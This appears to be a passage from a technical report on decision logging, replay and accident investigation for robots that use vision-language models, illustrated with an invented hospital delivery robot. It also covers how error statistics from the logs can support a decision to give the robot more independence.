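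The additions will also cover only high-risk AI, such as a safety component. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A learned function that slows the robot near patients would probably qualify. The Omnibus's introductory text excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, which probably rules out a function that remembers delivery rooms.

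If the hospital robot also identified passers-by by their faces, that function could be a high-risk use in its own right, and the AI Act's duties would apply to it directly from December 2027. Robots that are road vehicles or medical devices have their own product laws.

### Technical standards and rules for cars

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, for example, a person can ask the system for a brief explanation of its most recent activity. The standard therefore requires reasons only if the designer or customer chooses a level that includes them. Even then, an explanation for a user is not necessarily a stored record of the cause.

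ISO/IEC 24970 is specifically about logging in AI systems. In 2025 it was a draft international standard, and it covered requirements and a common information model for logging events. A manufacturer should check for a final version before designing a recorder around the draft.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets more specific rules for cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on certain roads. These cars must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and time and, for some events, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver braking. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data.

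These coded reasons help establish who was driving, but they would not explain why the software mistook a lorry for an empty lane. The rules also do not cover the Waymo cars that passed school buses, because the United States is not a party to the UN agreement under which countries apply them.

| Law or standard | Status in October 2026 | Reason or event |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, not directly to machinery | Events |
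| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety-related decision data, with no list of fields |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Reasons at some levels |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft in 2025 | Events |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Events, some with a coded reason |

None of these clearly requires the entry for cycle 4118 to list the memory, the cleaner's mark and the porter. A hospital that wants all three in the record should require them in its contract with the manufacturer, and should specify there how long to keep them and who stores the old versions of the memory and the map.

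## Reconstructing a decision: replay and accident investigation

A hospital that has kept the old versions of its robot's memory and map can rerun a past decision without moving the robot. In a *replay*, an engineer gives the recorded inputs to the recorded version of the software and checks whether it makes the same decision.

### Replaying the delivery to Room 12

For cycle 4118, in which the hospital robot took laboratory samples to Room 12, the engineer would work through these steps:

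1. She installs program 2.6, memory version 31 and rules version 12 on a test computer, and loads the map as it stood at 10:41.
2. She redirects all driving commands to a file, so that nothing moves.
3. She enters the nurse's instruction and the robot's position in bay 3, and sets the clock to 10:42:07 on 14 May.
4. When the software asks the porters' desk for help, she supplies the recorded answer, "Room 12".
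5. She compares each stage with the record and notes the first one that differs.

The clock matters because some rules depend on the date. Suppose the closed-corridor rule ignores marks more than 30 days old. If the engineer ran the replay on 20 June without resetting the clock, the cleaner's mark of 3 May would be 48 days old. The rule would ignore it, and the robot would choose Room 20.

The porter's answer is also an input. If the engineer rang the porters' desk again, she would learn what the porter thinks now, which may have changed after a month of hearing about the misplaced samples.

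She compares every stage because different sequences of decisions can lead to the same room. If the replay produced Room 12 as the first proposal, the final action would match the record but the earlier stages would not. She may have loaded the wrong memory, or the record may be wrong.

If every stage matches, she knows the recorded inputs and versions are enough to produce the decision. She can then remove the cleaner's mark and see whether the robot would have gone to Room 20. A match doesn't show that the inputs were accurate, since a replay with a faulty sensor reading will repeat the mistake.

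### Why the same software can decide differently

Replay works best on fixed rules. Abaza and colleagues wrote a separate copy of the word matcher in their Semantic Autonomy Stack and ran it on the published records of 212 decisions. It accepted or abstained as the robots' software had in all 212, and it chose the same destination in all 39 cases where the original had accepted a match. The robots were also consistent in one part of the physical trials, where they received 11 instructions repeatedly, for a total of 56 decisions. Each instruction led to the same destination through the same fixed check every time.

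A VLM is less predictable because it usually draws its answer at random from several possibilities, according to the probability it has given each one. Suppose it gives Room 12 a probability of 0.7 and Room 20 a probability of 0.3. The chance that the original answer and one replay agree is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

The two would therefore differ 42 per cent of the time, even with a perfect record.

Abaza and colleagues replayed each of 68 VLM decisions with three new random seeds, and their results show the effect. The second row of this table follows from their published counts.

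| Result of the replay | Times out of 204 |
|---|---|
| Same destination as in the physical trial | 137 |
| A different destination | 23 |
| An explicit answer of "no destination" | 21 |
| An unreadable answer | 23 |

The replay reached the original destination about two-thirds of the time. For 40 of the 68 decisions, the model gave the same answer with all three seeds. In 20 of the other 28, at least one answer was unreadable, so bad formatting contributed to the inconsistency. In the remaining eight, the answers were readable but differed.

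A record can reduce this variation if it includes the seed and the model's other settings. In a later test, the researchers compared three versions of their system on 28 instructions, with three seeds each. Each version sent all 84 questions to the model, and the researchers started a fresh copy of the model for each question. All three versions had the same outcome on every question.

Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat on every machine. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can affect the rounding. In Python, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a tiny difference can occasionally change which of two almost equally likely answers the system picks.

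If the seed is missing, the engineer should run the replay many times. If the model chooses Room 12 in 19 of 20 attempts, it will probably make the same choice again, and the hospital has to change the prompt, the map or the model. If it chooses Room 12 only once, the original answer was probably a chance result of sampling, and querying the model a second time might have revealed the error.

Replacing the model with a more consistent one would not help reconstruct the decision. Another model that Abaza and colleagues tested, gemma4:e2b, gave the same answer with all three seeds for 66 of the 68 decisions, but it reached the original destination in only 131 of 204 replays, slightly fewer than the original model.

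### Repeating a decision and repeating a movement

A replay can reproduce the command to drive to Room 12, but the robot may move differently if the floor is wetter, the battery is weaker or a trolley is in the way.

In the memory audit by Zhang and colleagues, restored runs in the simulator repeated exactly, including the path of the block. The physical robot did not reliably repeat even its direction, although the software reproduced the saved actions. After the opening movements, the robot acted on new camera images, so a small difference in the position of an object or an arm could change its later actions.

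In a simpler example from Abaza and colleagues, a robot chose place 9, failed to reach it, then chose it again and arrived, all in one run. The same decision led to different results, so the original motion log is better evidence about the robot's movement than a repeat of the drive.

The motion log has its own errors, because it records only the robot's estimate of its position. Abaza and colleagues checked this estimate against five printed markers left on the walls of their test floor for another experiment. The markers appeared in some of the 345 camera images from the trials, and 11 of these sightings were good enough to calculate where the robot had been. On average, the calculated position differed from the robot's estimate by 21 centimetres in one direction and 3 in the other.

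Ten of the 11 sightings were of the same marker, so the researchers could not tell whether the robot's estimate, the camera's mounting or something else was responsible. A replay should use the robot's own estimate because the software acted on it. An investigator who wants to know how close the robot came to a patient also needs an independent measurement.

### The "H sign" case

A missing input can stop an investigation just before it reaches an answer, as shown by the one mistake the fixed checks made in the sealed test of the Semantic Autonomy Stack. Asked "Where is the H sign?", the robot drove to place 23. The map had no such sign, so the robot should have asked for clarification.

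The record traces the choice of place 23 to the check that looks for a kind of object with only one candidate. The later checks confirmed that the command was valid, that place 23 was on the map and that the distance was acceptable. They could not catch the mistake because none of them compared the sign at place 23 with the sign in the instruction.

The record doesn't show which object the check found, so Abaza and colleagues looked for it in the program and the surrounding data. The program accepts a match with part of an object's name, so "sign" can match "stop sign". In the data for the previous instruction, the robot's object detector had reported a stop sign near place 23 with a confidence of 0.70. The map's permanent list of objects contained no stop sign, so the match probably came from the detector's list.

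That list changes as the robot moves, and the software did not save the version it used for this decision. Some parts of the explanation are therefore better supported than others.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The single-candidate check chose place 23 | Recorded for this decision |
| The check accepts part of an object's name | The saved program code |
| The detector had reported a stop sign near place 23 | Recorded for the previous instruction |
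| The stop sign was still on the list when the robot decided | Inferred |
| The check matched "sign" to that stop sign | Inferred |

An engineer could put the stop sign on a test list and run the instruction again. If the software chose place 23 through the same check, the explanation would be possible but not confirmed, because another object with "sign" in its name could have produced the same result.

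Requiring the check to match an object's full name would probably prevent the mistake under either explanation. But to find out whether the detector had reported something that wasn't there, the engineer would need the missing list, which would have taken up very little space.

Another result suggests that such lists often matter. Abaza and colleagues gave their system the same 28 instructions with and without the recorded list of detected objects, using three seeds for each. The destination changed in 27 of 84 comparisons. The number of correct results stayed at 16 of 28, because three instructions did better with the list and three did worse. Some of the changes may have come from the altered wording of the prompt, since any change to a prompt can affect a model's output. Even so, an engineer who replayed a decision without its object list could easily get a different destination and suspect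 the wrong component.

### The failures that nobody could replay

The 36 escalations without an accepted destination had no stored camera image, so the researchers could not replay them.

The two-thirds agreement in the replays therefore covers only decisions that originally led to an accepted destination, and the model might have been less consistent on the others.

The same gap reappeared when the researchers compared versions of their system on saved instructions. They had to leave out nine instructions because images were missing, including all three sealed instructions that had ended in an unreadable answer. The comparison therefore could not show whether another version would have handled those three.

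An investigator also needs access to the software. Abaza and colleagues published enough for anyone to repeat the matcher analysis, but repeating the comparison of whole systems requires protected code. They offer that code only to the journal's editor and reviewers, in confidence. A hospital could face the same problem if its manufacturer refused to release program 2.6 or went out of business. The hospital can ask for access in its contract, or have an independent archive hold a working copy.

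Some errors can be found without replay. Abaza and colleagues recounted the logs from their early development sessions and found that the fixed checks had settled 74 of 82 decisions, not 72 as they had first reported. They also corrected the average position error in five failed drives from 3.77 to 3.97 metres. Both corrections are small, but a published summary alone would not have been enough to make them.

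### From one decision to an investigation

Even a perfect replay of cycle 4118 would leave out most of what the hospital needs to know. It would show that the cleaner's mark blocked Room 20, but not why the mark was still there after eleven days.

In their paper on robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from aviation and healthcare. One is the *Swiss cheese model*, which treats safety as a series of defences, each with weaknesses, like slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators look for the weakness in every layer, including equipment, staff training and management decisions.

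The first failure behind the late samples was a mark with no expiry date. The robot's message to the porter then left out the recent deliveries to Room 20, and the porter remembered an old arrangement. When the robot arrived, it could not find the laboratory sign, so an investigator would also ask whether that result reached anybody who could act on it. The record helps with each point, but somebody still has to interview the cleaner, the porter and the staff near Room 12.

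Most accident and incident investigations are small. According to Winfield and colleagues, organisations such as airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of their own investigations each year, often of incidents in which nobody was harmed. These take days or weeks, while a major national inquiry takes months or years. A hospital is therefore more likely to need records that its own safety team can use than ones that only a specialist laboratory can decode.

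### Staged accidents with real investigators

Winfield (2022) wrote in a blog post that he had long been puzzled by how little research there was on investigating robot accidents. His project, RoboTIPS, aimed to change this by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. The organisers knew what had happened, so they could check the investigators' conclusions, which is rarely possible after a real accident.

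The first step took place online during the pandemic. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) describe interviews in which participants played witnesses to the aftermath of an accident. The scenario added two clues to the project's invented case of the elderly woman on the floor of her flat: her robot does not seem to have an internet connection, and she has bruises on her legs that fit a collision with it.

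A witness can report the bruises, which a recorder inside the robot would miss. The recorder could show whether the robot's fall detector ran and whether it tried to send an alert. Webb and colleagues wanted to learn how people observe and remember such an accident, so that the recorder's data could fill the gaps in witnesses' testimony.

The team then carried out three investigations in person. The care-robot and toy-robot entries below come from short accounts on the project's website (RoboTIPS, 2025).

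| | Care robot, July 2022 | Toy robot, June 2023 | Exoskeleton, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Accident involving a Pepper robot | Robot dog distresses a young girl | A box falls on a worker wearing a powered suit |
| What was acted out | Accident and investigation | Investigation only | Accident and investigation |
| Evidence | Scene, witnesses and robot logs | Witnesses and robot logs | Scene, suit, witnesses and suit logs |
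| Result | Investigators correctly worked out the robot's role | Investigators found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour | High confidence about the fall, low confidence about an earlier scuffle |

In the care-robot case, five volunteers acted out the scene with a robot that followed a preset program. One of the two investigators was an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. In the toy-robot case, the organisers had ethical and practical reasons not to stage the harm to the girl. In that story, a software virus had changed the robot's behaviour, adding to the stress of the girl's attachment to it.

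Both teams reached the right answer, which is encouraging, but the accounts are too short to show which log entries led them to it or whether the witnesses alone would have been enough.

### The exoskeleton investigation

Winfield and colleagues give a much fuller account of the exoskeleton case. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that supports its wearer's movements. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears one to lift boxes onto high shelves while a colleague, Mike, supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone, and a box falls on his face. A second supervisor finds him unconscious.

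Volunteers played Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, while a project member played an expert from the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand. The team cut the power to the exoskeleton as planned, when Paul was not moving a box.

The recorder saved 12 values once a second. Four came from sensors that measured electrical activity in the muscles of Paul's upper arms, and two were the resulting decisions to move the left or right elbow. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle data.

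Two volunteer investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone, and then read the log. They soon realised they had two accidents to explain.

| Question | Witnesses | Log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes; Paul said no | No arm movement during the scuffle; muscle data missing | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
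| Why did the box fall? | Paul said the suit stopped responding; the manager suspected that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement | Every value dropped to zero | The suit lost power, with high confidence |
| Why was Paul working alone? | He had ignored his manager's advice and had not waited for a supervisor | Nothing relevant | He broke the company's safety rules |

The log helped most with the second question. Paul and his manager had plausible but conflicting explanations, and the loss of power supported Paul's. The log didn't help with the third question, which was about advice and workplace rules.

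The investigators were right to report low confidence about the scuffle, because the evidence is weak even apart from the missing muscle data. A shove can take less than a second, so it could fall between two log entries. A person wearing an exoskeleton can also push somebody with a shoulder without bending either elbow.

Their high confidence about the power loss also depended on statements from Paul and the paramedic. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence, but later in the same paper they note that a row of zeros could mean either a robot failure or a recorder fault. They recommend adding a *heartbeat*, a regular entry which confirms that the robot is on and working. Paul said the suit had blocked his arm, and the paramedic could not move the arm because the suit was so stiff. Both accounts made a power failure more likely.

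The investigators recommended that colleagues keep a minimum distance from the wearer and that a manager's instruction to stop work be compulsory. They also recommended that the suit not freeze under a load when the power fails, and that it warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. The last recommendation came from an unplanned fault in the recorder that left data missing.

### What the investigators found difficult

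The two investigators struggled to understand the data from the muscle sensors and the control system, and had no exoskeleton expert on their team. They asked for software that could plot values over time or play back the recorded movements as an animation. A similar tool for the hospital robot could show the map as it was on 14 May, with Room 20 behind the closed corridor.

They also realized, looking back, that they could have asked more precise questions if they had read the log before the interviews. But they warned that a log can be both persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. One compromise would be for investigators to hear each witness's open account first, then read the log and return with specific questions.

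The case is limited evidence for decision records. The exoskeleton failed because it lost power, so the investigators never had to find out whether a memory, a rule or a request for help had caused an action. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the project's 2020 paper on robot accidents, although he did not know the story in advance.

Above all, the paper describes no investigation of the same accident without the log, and the project's accounts of the other two cases describe no such comparison either. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role, which is a reasonable judgement about the power loss. But the experiment can't show how often investigators without a log would have reached the same answer.

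### Asking a log questions

A program that answers questions about the log could have helped the exoskeleton investigators. In *Becoming Action-aware through Reasoning about Logged Plan Execution Traces*, Mösenlechner, Demmel and Beetz (2010) described a system that answers questions about a robot's behaviour from the logged steps of its plans. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) addressed the same problem for everyday users in *The "why did you do that?" button*, which Winfield and colleagues cite in their draft standard for the ethical black box.

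The simplest such program turns a question into a search. If a ward manager asks why the robot did not go to Room 20, the program finds the entry for cycle 4118, looks for a rule that blocked Room 20, and returns the rule's name and the date of the mark. It works only for the kinds of question its developers planned for, and only if the log uses consistent field names.

With a language model, the manager can ask in her own words. The model can translate her question into a search, read the entries it returns, and write a short answer. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, discusses the implications for accident investigations of robots that can now give detailed accounts of their own behaviour.

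Such an account can be no better than its source, and some questions need more than a search.

| Question about cycle 4118 | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Where did the robot take the samples? | The final action in the record |
| Why didn't it go to Room 20? | The result of the closed-corridor rule |
| How many other trips has that mark blocked? | A count of all entries that mention the mark |
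| Would it have gone to Room 20 without the mark? | A replay with the mark removed |
| Why did the porter choose Room 12? | An interview with the porter |

A language model could write fluent replies to all five from the log alone. The fourth reply would be a prediction and the last a guess, but both might sound as certain as the others.

The "H sign" case would be a good test for such a program. If asked why the robot drove to place 23, the program should answer that the single-candidate check chose the place and that the software did not save the list of objects. It could add that a stop sign appears in the previous entry and is a likely cause. Answering only that the robot had confused the H sign with a stop sign would present the researchers' reconstruction as fact.

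It would help if every statement in an answer included the number of the entry that supports it, so the manager could check it. The program should use an ordinary database search for counts, since a language model that reads hundreds of entries may miss some. The hospital should also save the questions and answers, because a staff member may delete a memory or clear a mark based on an answer.

### Testing whether people understand

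A controlled study could test whether decision records help people investigate incidents. Researchers would create incidents with known causes, such as an outdated memory, a forgotten mark or a porter's wrong answer, and randomly assign hospital technicians to two groups. Both groups would receive the motion log and the witness statements, and one would also receive the decision record.

The most direct measure is how many people in each group name the right cause and choose a repair that works. The time they take matters too, since investigators may not read a record that adds an hour to every investigation.

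Another measure is whether people can predict what the robot will do next. Suppose the cleaner's mark is still on the map the following day, and a nurse again sends samples to the laboratory. Someone with only the motion log might expect the robot to drive straight to Room 12, as it did before. The decision record shows that the robot asks for help after every block and did not store the porter's answer. Someone who understands this will expect it to propose Room 20, be blocked again for the same reason and ask the porters' desk again.

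The study should measure trust separately, because trust is a willingness to rely on the robot and can rise even when people understand the robot no better. The sentence "Room 12 chosen because the corridor to Room 20 was closed" may reassure a manager who still can't predict what the robot will do tomorrow. If the researchers asked only how much she trusted the robot, they would count the record as a success.

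They should also include records that look complete but give the wrong cause. A technician who understands the system might notice that the recorded reason conflicts with the map or the motion log, while one who just trusts the record would make the wrong repair. If the group with records did better when the records were accurate but worse when they were wrong, the hospital would know that its staff need training in checking records as well as reading them.

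## Using records to decide whether a robot may act more independently

Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 sample deliveries a month and, for 40 of them, asks the porters' desk which room to use. A manager proposes letting it choose the room itself. The robot can already drive to every room, so the proposal would change only what the hospital permits. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws this distinction between ability and permission for software agents. The decision records are the obvious evidence, but the hospital must decide which of them to read, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes it will accept.

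### Reviewing the records

The hospital should first write down the task and conditions, for example blood samples, ground floor, weekdays from 7:00 to 19:00, with program 2.6, memory 31 and rules 12. A good record under those conditions is weak evidence about delivering medicines at night. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a programming team that lets an AI agent install routine updates alone but requires a person to approve any plan to change the login system. The team keeps each permission as a separate, versioned decision, so it can revise one without changing the other.

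The hospital should set the limit on errors next, before anyone sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to pick a limit the robot already meets. Choosing a limit is hard even for regulators. EU rules compare an automated vehicle with a competent and careful human driver, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) leaves open how to turn that comparison into numbers. The hospital's comparison is easier because it can measure how often porters choose the wrong room. It should also consider whether staff can undo a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends matching human oversight of AI agents to the risk and reversibility of each action.

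The hospital can then sample the records. A random sample of 100 deliveries would include only about six in which the VLM chose the room, so it is better to sample each decision path separately. The results might look like this:

| Who or what chose the room | Deliveries | Sampled | Wrong room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 700 | 50 | 0 |
| Place name on the map | 200 | 50 | 1 |
| VLM | 60 | 50 | 5 |
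| Porter | 40 | 40 | 4 |

Scaling each sample up to all the choices made by its path gives an estimate of 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 wrong rooms among the robot's own 960 choices. That is about 1 per cent overall, but the VLM's error rate is 10 per cent. The hospital could let the robot act alone on its memory and map but have somebody confirm the VLM's choices. Whoever judges the sampled deliveries should work from the laboratory's own register, without knowing who or what chose each room.

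The hospital also needs to decide in advance what would end the permission, such as two wrong deliveries in a month. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose such a rule for AI agents that assist professionals. An agent gains independence in one skill at a time, and only after a person has approved the step. It loses that independence automatically if people have to correct too much of its work. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels of independence for coding agents, and an agent would also be demoted if a model upgrade made it do worse in replayed tests.

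Weber and Taneja measure performance by the correction rate, the share of outputs in a fixed-size batch that a person had to correct. To move up, an agent needs a rate that is below a set limit and lower than its rate three batches earlier. If the limit is 4 per cent and the rate has fallen from 8 to 3 per cent, the agent qualifies. As written, the rule would hold back an agent that needed no corrections in either batch, because zero is not lower than zero. Their pilot used a language model to judge the quality of written answers, so it doesn't show whether the rule prevents mistakes.

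### Promotion as a small grant of independence

The Semantic Autonomy Stack makes a similar decision by formula when it promotes a repeated VLM answer to a stored association, which a robot can then use without the model. In symbols, the promotion rule that Abaza and colleagues use is

f ≥ 3, c ≥ 0.80 and v ≥ 1

Here f is the number of recorded decisions for the instruction, c is the share that led to the most common destination, rounded to two decimal places, and v is the number of accepted VLM answers. With three or four decisions, all must lead to the same destination, because 2/3 and 3/4 are below 0.80, but with five, one may differ.

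None of these conditions tests whether the destination is right, so the more consistently the VLM makes a mistake, the less likely the rule is to catch it. Suppose the VLM wrongly answers "Room 12" with probability q each time a nurse asks for the laboratory. The chance that four independent answers are all "Room 12" is q⁴. If q is 0.5, that is about 6 per cent, so the rule will usually reject the mistake. If q is 0.9, the chance is about 66 per cent, and if the VLM always makes the mistake, promotion is certain.

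A rejected association may still be acceptable. In an early version of the system, a chair and the area near a radiator were both reasonable answers to a request for somewhere to sit and relax, but a model that alternated between them would fail the test.

These are the results for the three candidates from the physical trials, first in the original test and then in the replay with nine combinations of model and seed.

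| Candidate | Decisions for the most common destination | Original result | Promoted in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet gloves | 4 of 4 | Promoted | 9 of 9 |
| Quiet corner | 3 of 4 | Rejected | 8 of 9 |
| Deliveries | 2 of 4 | Rejected | 0 of 9 |

In the replay, "quiet corner" failed only with the largest of the three models, and only with one seed. Each of the eight promotions means only that the answers were consistent for that model and seed, so they don't show that the original rejection was a mistake. The result for "deliveries" is less complete because one of its four original camera images is missing.

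The trials also don't show that a minimum of 3 decisions and a required share of 0.80 are good limits. Every candidate had four decisions, so any minimum from one to four would have given the original results, and a minimum of five would have rejected all three candidates. Any required share from 0.76 to 1.00 would have made no difference.

A promoted association takes effect only when somebody installs the new memory file on a robot. At that point, a person who knows the building could check each new association against the actual rooms. Abaza and colleagues suggest independent confirmation before promotion as a future improvement.

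### How much a clean record proves

A review that finds no errors still leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is roughly 3/n.

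| Independent cases without an error | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

In the hospital's sample, the stored memory led to no errors in 50 deliveries, so its true error rate could be nearly 6 per cent. At 700 deliveries a month, that would mean about 40 deliveries to the wrong room. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the hospital would need about 300 cases without an error, or about 470 if it found one. It should choose the number of cases beforehand, because the 95 per cent confidence level would no longer hold if it kept adding cases until the result looked good enough.

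Decisions used to bound a robot's error rate need to be independent as well as numerous. In the physical trials of the Semantic Autonomy Stack, the 39 decisions from stored associations came from only five distinct instructions. The matcher gives the same answer whenever the instruction, memory and map are the same, so the repeats add almost no evidence about how it would handle other instructions. Even if all 39 decisions had led to the right place, reporting an upper bound of about 8 per cent (3/39) would be misleading. With five cases, the bound is 45 per cent.

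Repeated runs are more useful for testing the driving itself, because the floor, the battery and the people in the corridor change between trips. Abaza and colleagues' robots reached the selected place in 162 of the 164 valid runs in which they set off. They did much worse in tests of whether they chose the right place, so a hospital that counted only arrivals would have overestimated how ready they were to work alone.

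### The sealed test

For that test, the first author wrote 28 instructions and listed the acceptable responses to each. The researchers sealed both before the first run, so nobody could adjust the answers to suit the robot. Twenty-four of the instructions covered six kinds of request at four levels of difficulty. The system responded acceptably to all six at the first level, two at the second, four at the third and two at the fourth. It also responded acceptably to three of the four remaining instructions.

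| Outcome | Times |
|---|---|
| Acceptable destination | 17 |
| Wrong destination | 6 |
| Drove when it should have asked for clarification | 2 |
| Unreadable answer from the VLM | 3 |

The fixed checks made five of these decisions without the VLM, and one was wrong, the case of the "H sign". An observed error rate of one in five is very imprecise. The researchers used the *Wilson interval*, a standard range for a proportion p̂ observed in n cases:

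(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, p̂ = 0.2 and n = 5, the interval runs from 3.6 to 62.5 per cent, so the fixed checks might be wrong anywhere from once in 28 decisions to more than half the time.

The VLM path gave an acceptable result for 13 of its 23 instructions. By the same formula, its failure rate is between about 26 and 63 per cent. This overlaps heavily with the range for the fixed checks, so the test can't show which path is more reliable. The whole system gave an acceptable result for 17 of 28 instructions, which implies an acceptable rate of between 42 and 76 per cent. These ranges assume that the instructions resemble a random sample of everyday requests, but the researchers made many of them difficult on purpose.

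The test also shows why a hospital should agree on the right answers before a review. For 25 instructions, both the first author and the independent evaluator named destinations, but their lists matched exactly for only 14. The evaluator excluded a room used as both a laboratory and an office, which changed two of the verdicts. For a request for "a plant or sunlight", he accepted a north-facing window that the original answers had excluded. These differences nearly cancelled out in the total score, but a hospital with a shared laboratory and office might have to decide whether that room is a correct destination for hundreds of deliveries.

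### Decisions whose results nobody saw

The manager wants the robot to handle the 40 deliveries a month that it now refers to the porters. The records of these deliveries contain the porter's choice and its result, but not what would have happened if the robot had chosen. Similarly, when the closed-corridor rule vetoes a trip, nobody knows whether the robot could have driven through safely.

The hospital can at least calculate the range of possible error rates if the robot handled every delivery itself. The robot makes an estimated 10 mistakes in the 960 deliveries it already handles alone. If it got all 40 referred deliveries right, the total would stay at 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. If it got them all wrong, the total would be 50, or 5 per cent. The records can't narrow this range, and it would be unwise to assume that the robot's usual error rate applies to the referred deliveries, because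 it asks for help when a delivery is difficult.

The choices a VLM would have made without the robot's memory can differ a good deal from the recorded ones. Abaza and colleagues gave two familiar instructions to both robots, first with the stored memory and then with an empty one. With the stored memory, all four combinations of robot and instruction led to a destination without the VLM. With the empty memory, the VLM decided, and each time it chose a different destination from the one reached before. For one instruction, the destination changed from a toilet to a radiator. Emptying the memory also removed background information from the VLM's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. But records from normal use would not have shown this difference, because they don't include the VLM's choices when the memory decides.

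### Shadow operation

A safer way to fill the gap is *shadow operation*, in which the robot records the choice it would have made while a person makes the real decision. When a rule blocks Room 20, the software picks an alternative, saves it with the time and then asks the porter. The robot follows the porter's answer. The porter shouldn't see the software's choice first, because a busy person may simply accept it.

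Weber and Taneja's framework starts similarly. At first, an agent only observes. It then produces drafts that have no effect until a supervisor reviews them.

After 100 questions, the hospital could compare both choices with the laboratory's register. In this invented example, the robot does almost as well as the porters:

| | Porter right | Porter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 82 | 7 |
| Robot wrong | 8 | 3 |

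The robot would have been wrong 11 times, and the porters were wrong 10 times. If the robot's error rate held for the 40 monthly questions, it would add about four mistakes, bringing the total to roughly 14 in 1,000 deliveries. This estimate is much more useful than a range from 10 to 50, although the Wilson interval for 11 in 100 still runs from 6 to 19 per cent.

Comparing the robot only with the porters would be misleading. The seven cases where only the robot was right would count against it. In the three cases where both were wrong, they may have agreed because they made the same mistake, such as relying on the laboratory's old location in Room 12. The hospital therefore has to check some of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

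Shadow operation also can't show all the effects the robot's choice would have. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the decision-making part of a household robot on videos of somebody's morning routine. For each image, they compared the task the software suggested, such as bringing milk, with the task they had labelled as right. This tests timing well, but a recording can't show how the person would have reacted if the robot had brought the milk.

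### When the robot asks less often

If the robot asks the porters 40 questions in April and only 10 in August, it may have learned the building or become too confident. The count alone isn't enough to tell which, just as a low number of vetoes isn't enough to tell whether a policy is safe.

In the Semantic Autonomy Stack, escalations can fall just because the software has stored an answer. Before "wet gloves" was promoted, all five decisions about it went to the VLM. After somebody installed the association on the second robot, that robot made the next four decisions without the VLM. Escalations would have fallen just as much if the stored destination had been wrong.

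A robot can also escalate less often without its decisions getting better or worse. In an offline comparison of 38 instructions with three seeds each, Abaza and colleagues switched off the stored associations and let the other fixed checks run first. This reduced VLM calls from 114 to 99, and every decision was the same as when the VLM handled all of them. Both versions were right about 24 of the 38 instructions.

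A design change can affect the count. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) describes an update that makes Tesla's driver-assistance software keep trying to recover from certain errors that previously triggered an immediate handover to the driver. This happened twice during a drive from Los Angeles to New York without any human takeover, and the software recovered both times. By the earlier formula, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent. A count of handovers would omit both recoveries, so a log should record each attempted recovery as a separate event.

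To find out why its robot asks less often, the hospital could run April's software on August's instructions and check the deliveries that the old version would have asked about but the new one handled alone. If there were 30 of these, one delivery to the wrong room would suggest that the robot has improved, while nine would suggest that it is overconfident.

The review should also include cases in which the robot should have done nothing. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the version with the most structured memory was best at recognising when to help, but it was worse than systems without memory at holding back when the person needed no help. A hospital that counted only successful deliveries could miss such mistakes.

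### Reviewers who stop looking

Weber and Taneja warn that a fall in the number of corrections can mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency in people who supervise automation but provide no new measurements of it. They recommend *seeded checks*, in which somebody mixes known mistakes into the work to see whether the reviewer notices them.

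The results can also correct the error count. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 records each month, and the hospital adds 20 entries with a deliberately wrong room.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes found | 40 | 15 |
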